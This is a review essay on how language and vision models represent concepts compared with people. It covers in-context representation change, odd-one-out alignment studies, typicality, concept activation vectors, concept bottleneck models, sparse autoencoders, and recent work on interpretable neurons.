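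Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed sixteen words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, and gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, only the sequence and not the grid. Once the sequence was long enough, the model's internal representations of the words had rearranged into the shape of the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one, matching the words' positions on the ring.

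To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i and j

where hᵢ is the representation of word i. Suppose the order is apple, car, bird, and each representation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 5 and 1, E is 25 + 16, or 41. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, E falls to 2. In the experiments, E reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting which words could come next.

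The new arrangement did not always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the model learned to follow the new order, but the two strongest dimensions of its representation kept the normal order and the next two showed the scrambled one. This looks like the compromise between stored and constructed concepts, in which context adds to what is already stored.

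However, a model may not be able to use what it has represented. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if it is present but plays no causal part in the response. After confirming that four open models learned such grids and lines, they showed each model pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "two places down on the grid", and asked it to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time for rules of one or two steps. Picking any neighbour seen in the sequence would have scored 33% on the one-step rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

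Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These two models did better than the open models when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both are more than a year old, and newer models may do better. The researchers didn't test people, who might struggle to recover a grid from a sequence of 1,500 words.

Ordinary conversation can change representations too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarized the separation as

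M = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)], over all questions q

where φ is an answer's score along that direction. If "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2 for the question of whether sound can travel through a vacuum, that question adds 5 to M.

The researchers then gave the model a prewritten conversation about whether it was conscious. M stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences), so the answers had changed sides. The same happened with a conversation about chakras in which the model was portrayed as calling itself a god. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

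Context therefore selectively changed which statements the model represented as factual. However, the direction may never have measured factuality. An early version reversed even for science questions when a prompt announced "opposite day", so the researchers fitted a new one that did not. The new direction may still track what the character in the conversation would say, and this uncertainty makes it hard to read concepts from activations.

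Other relations among concepts hardly change with context. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word for each. They varied the examples that came before the description and compared how the model arranged the concepts. The arrangement after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. But these examples used words in their ordinary senses, so, unlike Park and colleagues' sequences, they did not call for a different arrangement.

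### Whether models and people find the same things similar

A system whose concepts change with context might still arrange them differently from people. Researchers often test this with an odd-one-out task, which involves picking the item least like the other two from a set such as a lion, a banjo and a car. Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's representations to predict people's choices and were right 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and disagreement among people limits any prediction to about 67.7%, so the model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over guessing. Its predictions were worst when people had relied on colour or texture. The people had seen pictures, while the model had only text.

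The same representations did better on other tasks. They put 90.6% of objects in the category people had chosen. Their similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Xu and colleagues also predicted how people rated things on particular features, such as the speed or size of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation was 0.82. One set of representations could therefore produce different orderings for different purposes. A cheetah, for example, comes near the top for speed and in the middle for size.

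Researchers can also ask a model for its judgments directly. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that compared how people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 picked the odd one out in groups of objects, using 1,854 objects in all. The researchers summarized each set of choices in 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". The models' dimensions aligned strongly with the human ones.

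Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, made the broadest comparison, with 77 open models and 128 objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers turned the answers into a map, rotated and scaled it to fit a map of human judgments, and calculated

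R² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (total squared variation in the human map)

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a good fit, ahead of the number of parameters. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse fit once the researchers controlled for other factors, though they tested few such models. GPT-5.4 fitted the human map less well than some open models with much lower scores on standard tests, and FastText did surprisingly well. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily arrange concepts in a more human way.

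*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that human concepts were more stable across tasks than those of language models. It compared several ways of measuring similarity, including lists of features and choices among three items. People's concepts had much the same structure in every task. The structure estimated from models of the GPT-3 era varied with the task, and one estimate sometimes accounted for less than half of the variation in another from the same model. This complicates the contrast between rigid machines and flexible people. Those models are now several generations old, but the method could be used on current ones, since it only requires their answers.

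### Typicality and compression

Some studies find that models can distinguish typical members of a category from atypical ones, while others find that they barely can. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is in the second group. It digitized classic data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the representations of more than 40 language models.

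The models' groupings matched the human categories fairly well. At the best layer, agreement averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also measured how close a word such as "robin" was to "bird" in each model's input layer, and compared this with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, a small model from 2018, but below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

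*From Tokens to Thoughts* also compares how efficiently people and models compress information. A division of items X into groups C gets the score

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group)

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items, this is 1 bit if they are in two groups of four and 3 bits if each has its own group. A lower L therefore means larger, tighter groups. All the models' groupings had a lower L than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards compression, while people keep less efficient categories that are richer in meaning.

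The comparison favours the models, though, because the researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, a standard method that minimizes the second term of L. People didn't form categories such as furniture to minimize distances inside a neural network. The models' lower scores may therefore partly result from the use of k-means, and they can't by themselves show that the human categories are richer. L also had no significant correlation with performance on a broad test of knowledge.

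Studies of models' output, such as those cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, find more sensitivity to typicality. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested Italian categories by checking whether a model assigned a higher probability to a common example being "a type of" the category than to a rare one. Llama 3.1 70B did best, and its accuracy was almost 20% higher when people named one example much more readily than the other.

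The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The input layer holds a word's representation before the rest of the network has processed it, so it may be a poor guide to how the model will answer. Shani and colleagues also examined deeper layers, but those that best separated the categories matched human typicality even less well. A model might hold information about typicality in a form that distances between representations don't capture, or it might have learned sentences about robins and penguins without organizing its categories around typicality. Shani and colleagues could not test closed models such as GPT-5, whose internal representations are not public.

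### Vectors, words and borrowed goals

Piantadosi and colleagues offer the most optimistic account of these results. They argue that vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, can support everything people do with concepts. The meaning of a vector comes from how a system uses it. A computer can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two fractions with the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

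A number is a numerator only because of its role in a rule. Similarly, "postage stamp" may get much of its meaning from its relations to letters, delivery and payment.

On this account, typicality is distance between vectors, so a robin can be a more typical bird than a penguin because its vector is closer to the one for "bird". A definition is a phrase that leads to the same vector as the word it defines. For an ad hoc category, a phrase such as "things to take from your home in a fire" produces a new vector that can be used like the vector for a single word. Theories consist of vectors tied together to represent relations, using operations like those in Lynn's program. A person could store one vector for chairs and transform it differently to judge similarity, list features or choose something to stand on, which would make concepts both stable and flexible.

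This shows that vectors are a suitable medium. But vectors can imitate almost any system, so using them explains little about a particular one, and a model could use vectors and still have rigid concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that no current model covers the full range of human conceptual ability. When they wrote in 2024, models still handled causes, analogies and new combinations poorly, and could fail on a simple task but succeed on a slight variation of it.

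According to Lupyan and colleagues, text might teach a model so much about concepts because a vocabulary contains abstractions that a culture has developed over generations and that few individuals could invent. Number words are their main example, since people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even if they live among people who count. Language also seems to help people attend to one property at a time, an ability that ad hoc categories depend on. Some people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour.

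If Lupyan and colleagues are right, a model trained on text learns from the way many people have already categorized things. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with GPT-4's similarity judgments for colours and consonants, which reproduced patterns found in people although the model had received no images or sound. But the poor predictions for colour and texture in Xu and colleagues' study suggest that a model can learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow without learning how much colour matters to someone looking at three objects.

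Sceptics reply that a model can reproduce the language of flexible concepts without having any use for them. Lynn and colleagues make a version of this argument, and Xu and colleagues summarize a related one, based on models making errors unlike people's and changing their answers when the wording changes trivially. The claim about goals is harder to assess. A model doesn't need to change a light bulb itself and gets its goal from the user, but people often work towards someone else's goals too. Someone sent to find something to stand on can choose a chair without wanting to climb it, so another person's goal is enough for goal-dependent categorization.

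The assistant also understands why the goal matters, so they might notice a loose leg or a ceiling that is too high, even if nobody mentioned either. If models can't do this, the sceptics have found a difference in how concepts work, not just in where goals come from.

### What would count as evidence

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk abstract, proposes studying models with methods from research on animals, infants and people with brain injuries. Scientists have long used these methods to work out what their subjects understand without relying on fluent answers, so they could be useful for models whose fluency is misleading. The abstract reports no experiments. It describes current models as succeeding and failing in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that the differences may reveal something essential to what people mean by a concept.

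A single good score would therefore be weak evidence. A better test would check whether the same concept supports several tasks, as the comparison of feature lists and similarity judgments did for people. It would also check whether a model can use something it has just learned in a new way, which the open models failed to do on the grid.

The chair example suggests a way to test whether having no goals of its own impairs a model's categorizing. A researcher could invent some objects, as with the greeble, and mention in passing that one has a loose leg and another is damp. The model would then have to choose something to stand on and something to burn, without being reminded of either fact. The loose leg should matter only for standing and the damp only for burning. Because the objects are invented, the model couldn't have memorized the answers. People would need to take the same test, since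 they also overlook things. If a model matched people across many such cases, its lack of goals would not have impaired its categorizing.

### The four rows for these models

The contrast that Lynn and colleagues drew applies unevenly once a system can handle phrases or prompts.

| Row | CLIP with a user's phrases | Language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The user expresses a goal by choosing the phrases | A goal in the prompt can change the whole answer |
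| Construction | New phrases, but the same representation of the picture | Representations can reorganize as the text continues |
| Context | Enters only through the phrases | Becomes part of the representation |
| Fit to the percept | Several phrases can score well | The answer can name several concepts |

The row on context does not hold for language models. Lynn and colleagues wrote that AI systems can use context only to choose among existing classes, but in the grid experiments, context changed the representations themselves. CLIP is closer to the original description, although a small addition, as in OAK, can make its image representations depend on context too.

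The construction row is wrong if it means that AI concepts are static. Models also do well on at least one test of blending. *Probing and Inducing Combinational Creativity in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used 666 images in which artists had combined different things, and the best models understood them better than the average person but less well than experts. Models still differ from people in two narrower ways. As Lynn notes, what a model picks up within a conversation is temporary, and the model has trouble using some of the structure it builds there.

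The limit in the fit row does not apply to what these models can produce. A language model can say that a chair is a seat, a step and possible firewood. It may still be poor at judging when a second concept is a good one, since models were bad at predicting where human readers would disagree.

The difference in the function row still holds better than the others, but in a weaker form. Language models do not treat one set of classes as objectively valid, and they can categorize according to a goal. But they usually need to be given the goal in words, whereas a person standing in a dark kitchen already has a reason to look at the chair differently.

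## What the difference means for interpretability

If a model groups things differently from people, an explanation of the model in people's words can mislead them. A concept-based explanation accounts for a model's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as "it has a backrest". Researchers turned to such explanations because older kinds were often ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that accepts a photograph of a red sports car. A map of the pixels that most affected the output would highlight the car, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier responded to the object being a car, red or sporty. Someone with only the map couldn't predict what the classifier would do with a red van.

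Naming a property helps explain a model only if the name keeps the same meaning for the reader and corresponds to something stable in the model, so that "red" refers to the same pattern of activity from one picture to the next. Human concepts are often less stable than that. Whether an object counts as near depends on the camera, and whether a chair is good to stand on depends on the height of the ceiling. Concept activation vectors, concept bottleneck models and sparse autoencoders all rely on names being stable, but they fail in different ways when they aren't.

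### A direction for each concept

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, represent a concept as a direction in the space of a network's learned features. To find the direction for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

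The researcher then measures how the score for a class responds to a small step in that direction. If h is the list of activations and zₖ(h) is the score for class k, the sensitivity is

S = ∇zₖ(h) · v

where ∇zₖ(h) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. If S is positive for "zebra", making the activations slightly more "striped" raises the zebra score. The method's summary score for a class is the share of its pictures for which S is positive.

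The toy network with the classes chair, stool and ladder shows what happens when the concept shifts. Its chair score is 1.5 times the surface feature plus the backrest feature, so ∇z for "chair" is (1.5, 1). For "stool" it is (2, −1). Suppose two researchers test whether being "good to stand on" counts towards these classes. One works in a kitchen and collects pictures of stools, crates and low steps. The other works in a stairwell with a four-metre ceiling and collects only pictures of ladders, which have little surface and no backrest.

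| Examples of "good to stand on" | Direction (surface, backrest) | Sensitivity of "chair" | Sensitivity of "stool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Stairwell | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.7 | −0.4 |

This layer feeds the scores directly, so the sensitivity is the same for every picture. The summary score for "chair" is therefore 100% with the kitchen examples and 0% with the stairwell ones, even though the network is the same. Neither researcher has made a mistake. Each vector reflects what someone took the phrase to cover when choosing the examples, and a reader who sees only the phrase can't tell which examples they chose.

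The method works better when two concepts fit the chair equally well, because "seat" and "step" each get their own vector and the chair score can be sensitive to both. But if nearly all the seats in the example pictures would also hold a standing adult, the two vectors will point in almost the same direction. A positive sensitivity to "step" then doesn't show whether the network responded to anything beyond "seat".

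### Named concepts between the picture and the answer

A concept bottleneck model builds the names into the network. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in 2020. The model first predicts a set of named concepts c from the picture x, then predicts the answer y from the concepts alone:

P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) P(c | x)

The last step is usually simple enough for a person to follow. Suppose a model predicts whether an object is safe to stand on from two concepts, "flat top" and "sturdy legs", each between 0 and 1:

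score = 2 × flat + 3 × sturdy − 4

If the kitchen chair gets 0.9 for "flat top" and 0.8 for "sturdy legs", the score is 0.2, which converts to a probability of 0.55. The explanation is the list of concepts with their values and weights. A person who notices a loose leg can also change "sturdy legs" to 0.1, which lowers the probability to 0.13. Neither of the other two methods lets people correct the model so directly.

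The drawback is that someone must define the concepts before training, because the model learns them from labelled pictures. If the labellers had kitchens in mind when they marked objects as "high enough", the model will apply the same standard in a stairwell. A developer can avoid this by making the object's height and the ceiling's height separate concepts, which the model compares in its last step. This works for "high enough" and "near", but it is much harder for "green", because nobody has listed the circumstances that affect what counts as green.

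An object that fits two concepts equally well, such as "seat" and "step", causes no difficulty for a concept bottleneck model if the model scores each concept separately and the labellers marked both.

A bottleneck can also carry information that its concept names don't cover. Marconato and colleagues describe a test with pictures of simple white shapes on a black background. A network learns to report each shape's kind and size from pictures in which the shape is always in the centre. The researchers then freeze this part, and a second part has to use the reported kind and size to work out whether a shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left. It should do no better than chance, but it often does, so the two concepts must contain some information about position. This is called concept leakage, and it means that an explanation that cites "size" is partly about position. It happens even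 when people have labelled every training picture for both concepts.

### Features that get their names afterwards

A sparse autoencoder starts from the model's activations instead of a list of human concepts. It is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each list of activations a as a sum of a few learned features:

s = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here W and b are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, sⱼ is the strength of feature j, and dⱼ is its direction. Training minimizes

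L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |sⱼ|

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes using many features at high strength. For the kitchen chair in the toy network, a is (2, 1). An autoencoder could rebuild this from a surface feature of strength 2 and a backrest feature of strength 1, for a total strength of 3. It could also use a single feature along (0.89, 0.45) with a strength of 2.24. If many of the pictures show chairs with these proportions, training will favour the single feature because its penalty is smaller.

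A person or a language model then names the feature, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If these are all chairs, "seat with a back", "dining furniture" and "thing to stand on" could all describe them. To tell which name is right, researchers need to test inputs that fit only one, such as a crate or a park bench. When a human concept shifts, the feature stays the same because training used no human concepts. Only the name becomes wrong, and researchers can replace it without retraining anything.

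The features are less stable than this suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across random seeds among the method's failure modes. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. Since the model was the same each time, many of the features must reflect the autoencoder as much as the model.

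### A causal test for a borrowed name

Marconato and colleagues propose an exact condition for when a human name fits a machine's concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each property the person understands, such as a chair's height or redness. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the model's representation. If a machine variable responds only to the height knob, the person can call it "height".

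Let G₁, G₂ and so on be the properties, and let Mⱼ be a machine variable that people are supposed to understand. The representation is aligned if every such variable has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) is the one property matched with variable j, Nⱼ is random noise and μⱼ is some function. Every property the person understands must have at least one matching variable. Two further conditions make the match usable:

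- While the matched property stays fixed, changing any other property leaves Mⱼ the same.
- As the matched property increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

| Machine variable | Responds only to height | Always rises or always falls | Can take the name "height" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × height | yes | yes | yes |
| −height | yes | yes | yes |
| height + 10 × redness | no | yes | no |
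| (height − 45)² | yes | no | no |

The last variable depends only on height, yet it has the same value for a 35-centimetre chair and a 55-centimetre one. Many researchers had aimed only for disentanglement, which means keeping properties separate in a representation. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to the first condition alone, so a disentangled representation can still be impossible to interpret.

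The definition is causal because it concerns what happens when someone changes a property. If all the tall chairs in a collection, and no others, were red, a variable for redness would correlate perfectly with height. But painting a tall chair blue would change that variable without changing the chair's height, so the variable would not meet the definition.

The same definition applies when a person's concepts replace the world's properties. Marconato and colleagues accept that these concepts vary with expertise and possibly with the task. An explanation that mentions "intraepithelial" may be essential for a doctor but useless to the patient. A model can therefore be aligned with one person's concepts for one task, but "aligned with human concepts" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose concepts.

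The uncrewed aircraft example shows how a change of task can break alignment. Suppose a pilot judges how near a target is by how far it lies inside the equipment's range, while the model has a variable for distance. A target 0.2 miles away is 0.1 miles inside the first camera's 0.3-mile range, and a target 1.7 miles away is 0.1 miles inside the radio's 1.8-mile range. The pilot considers both equally near, but the model's variable is 0.2 for the first and 1.7 for the second. The variable can be labeled "near" only while the equipment stays the same.

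### When a missing concept upsets the others

A bottleneck with too few concepts either loses accuracy or needs a side channel for the information that its named concepts leave out. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect a missing concept. They imagine a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

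Their method trains three models on the same activations: a bottleneck model, a sparse autoencoder and a small ordinary network that performs the task. The bottleneck supplies a vector for each named concept, and the autoencoder supplies one for each unnamed feature. The ordinary network determines how to compare them, using the product

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀFv, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ

Here p is the network's probability for one of two answers, g lists how fast its score rises with each activation, and the average covers examples near the boundary between the answers. The factor p(1 − p) makes small steps near a class boundary matter most in categorical perception. Dividing the product by the lengths of the two vectors gives a similarity between −1 and 1.

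Let Z be the similarity between two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed feature. The feature frustrates the pair if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

For example, positive and negative sentiment in a headline tend to exclude each other, but strong emotion occurs with both. If Z is −0.6 and the two similarities with strong emotion are 0.7 and 0.5, the product of those two is 0.35, which is positive while Z is negative. The size of this product measures how frustrated the pair is. For each pair, the method uses the feature with the largest such product, then averages over all pairs.

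Parisini and colleagues first tested this on simulated travellers, in 50 runs on a flat Earth and 50 on a round one. The score was reliably higher on the round Earth (p = 0.005), whereas an ordinary geometric comparison that left out the task showed no clear difference. On 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of the bottleneck models. The ordinary networks did equally well whether the hidden concepts conflicted with the named ones or reinforced them, so the task had not become harder.

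The tests on real data used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic, and photographs of gulls and terns. In each test, a bottleneck model learned either two concepts or the same two plus a third that the researchers knew to be frustrating. For the headlines, the third concept was sentiment intensity. For the birds, the first two concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the third was a solid wing pattern. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two in both tests (p = 0.049 for each).

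That is a narrow margin, and the ten rounds of testing behind each result reused much of the same data. The researchers also chose sets of concepts that already had the right pattern, so it isn't clear how often the method would find a missing concept that nobody suspected. They call the pattern a "contradiction", which is too strong. Two properties can each have a correlation of 0.5 with a third and −0.3 with each other without any inconsistency. This is surprising only to someone who expects two properties that are positively correlated with a third to be positively correlated with each other.

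Even so, the idea fits situated concepts well, because the missing concept can be an unrecorded circumstance. A target is usually more likely to count as near when its distance is shorter. But longer-range equipment makes more targets count as near, and pilots may use it mostly for distant ones. Range would then be positively associated with both nearness and distance, although these two exclude each other, as in the pattern of signs in the headlines. A model that recorded distance and "near" but not the equipment might therefore show frustration.

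### Whether people notice an imprecise explanation

These differences matter less if people can see when a concept doesn't match. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether they can with 33 participants, aged 20 to 68, from a university's volunteer pool. They judged a mock AI system that appeared to classify pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not, and to explain each decision with snippets from other pictures it had found similar. Müller made the explanations for sixty pictures by hand to control exactly how each one differed from the picture it explained.

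| Type of explanation | Action in the snippets | Relation to the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | same as in the picture | same |
| Generalization | varied | same |
| Wrong action | the same wrong action every time | same |
| Wrong relation | same as in the picture | varied |
| Irrelevant | no match, only a surface likeness such as clothing | no match |

A person's location affects danger more than their activity does. Müller therefore expected participants to rate the system as highly for generalizations as for precise matches, since a system that groups all kinds of activity on the tracks together seems to have learned what makes a scene dangerous. Participants were very sensitive to errors about the tracks, but they rated generalizations below precise matches and about the same as explanations that consistently got the action wrong.

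Participants named each concept and gave a reason for each rating, but the instructions let them decide what the ratings should reflect. Someone could have recognized a generalization and still given it a lower rating because the snippets looked less like the picture. The participants were not railway staff, although even train drivers disagree about which scenes are dangerous.

The result is a particular problem for goal-derived categories. An accurate set of snippets for "things to save from a fire" might show a dog, a stereo and a photograph album. If people take variety as a sign of error, they will trust a model that matches on appearance more than one that has learned the category they care about.

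### New words for machine concepts

Been Kim, who led the work on concept activation vectors, has since argued that human vocabulary is not enough to understand AI. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, researchers once found a unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues suggest a separate word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind people that the model's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

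They also propose words for concepts that people lack. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move is still unclear. In chess, however, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters, who had not known them before.

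Hewitt and colleagues showed how a new word might work by adding entries to a language model's vocabulary and training only the lists of numbers that represent them. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another controlled their variety. A third stood for the model's own standard of a good answer, so people could ask for answers that met this standard and examine them.

Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect the gap to close as models improve. They argue that models which outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. They accept the objection that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough, but point out that nobody could hold a conversation about houses if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. They also reject a complete map of a network's parts as a substitute, because biologists have mapped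 every connection in a small worm's nervous system without thereby understanding it.

Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ, and their experiments don't test this. Their proposal to coin new words for machine concepts also shares a problem with existing words. If a model's representation of a good answer changes with the context, the meaning of a new word for it will shift too, and people will have no everyday experience to help them notice. The grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's concepts by studying positions where those concepts applied. Without something similar, a new word lets people refer to a machine concept before they understand it, as Hewitt and colleagues say.

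*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a limited set of a model's representations is available for report and flexible reasoning, and that much more processing happens automatically. That automatic processing could involve many machine concepts without names, but a representation the model can't report may still match an ordinary human concept. People have the concept "balance", for example, even though they can't easily describe how they balance on a bicycle.

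### Neurons with one main job

Research from October and November 2026 seems at first to favour the existing vocabulary. Most researchers had given up on naming single neurons because many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt to separate these concepts.

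In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. Preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

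A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a related model in more detail. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialized sections raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of what a neuron does also predicted whether it would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text.

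Anthropic published similar results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely.

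The "John" neuron has one stable job, but that job doesn't match a category people ordinarily use. People would group a hacking tool with a Gospel only if they were looking for things called John. "One main job" therefore means that a neuron consistently does the same thing inside the model. It doesn't mean that its job has the boundaries of a human concept, or that it would pass Marconato and colleagues' test for taking a human name. Tigges and colleagues say that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept, and Cammarata's figure depends on the same choice.

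*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports the distinction with a practical test that used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled. A neuron can be consistent and still have a different boundary for "harmful" from the labellers'. The labellers' boundary may also shift, since instructions for handling a poison mean different things to a pharmacist and a moderator.

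*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions whether neurons each have such a clear job. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their prediction error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron's job were clear, a model could still be very hard to explain if each token involves hundreds of thousands of neurons. The study does not test the 90% figure, which the group plans to do next.

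The evidence from image models conflicts. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of one classifier were easy to interpret after changes to its architecture. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that represent each class by about five features and have fewer features than classes. This design rules out superposition in those features, yet some still responded to both birds and cars. Having so few features for so many classes may encourage mixing, so the result may not carry over to language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that combinations of neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier, gave fuller and clearer explanations than single neurons.

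### Several explanations of one behaviour

Even a network with perfectly stable parts may have more than one correct explanation. For example, a tiny network can use two units to control a lamp that lights when exactly one of two switches is up.

| Switches up | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Lamp (unit 1 − unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that unit 1 detects "either switch", unit 2 detects "both switches", and the lamp lights for either but not both. Another is that the network counts the switches that are up, with unit 1 detecting "at least one" and unit 2 detecting "at least two". A third is that the network lights the lamp if it detects either "left up, right down" or "right up, left down". All three explanations perfectly predict when the lamp lights.

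Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that only reproduce a model's outputs from those whose steps also match its internal activity. Requiring this match rules out the explanation with separate left and right checks, because neither unit can tell the left switch from the right, but both "either" and "at least one" remain possible. They hold that each model has a single ideal explanation, and could reply that these two are the same explanation in different words. The wording still matters for predicting what a similar network with three switches would do.

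Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, reach a similar conclusion from a definition. They call a model m interpretable to a person if translating its output gives the same result as translating its input and letting the person work out the answer:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here τ is the translation and h is the person's own reasoning. More than one translation can satisfy this equation, but not all do. For unit 1, "either" and "at least one" work, but "both" fails whenever only one switch is up.

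The alternatives sometimes differ in more than wording. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. They found that several different subsets of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one subset could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the standard causal tests for matching the same network. The networks were tiny, which made a complete search possible, so the number of alternatives in a large model is unknown.

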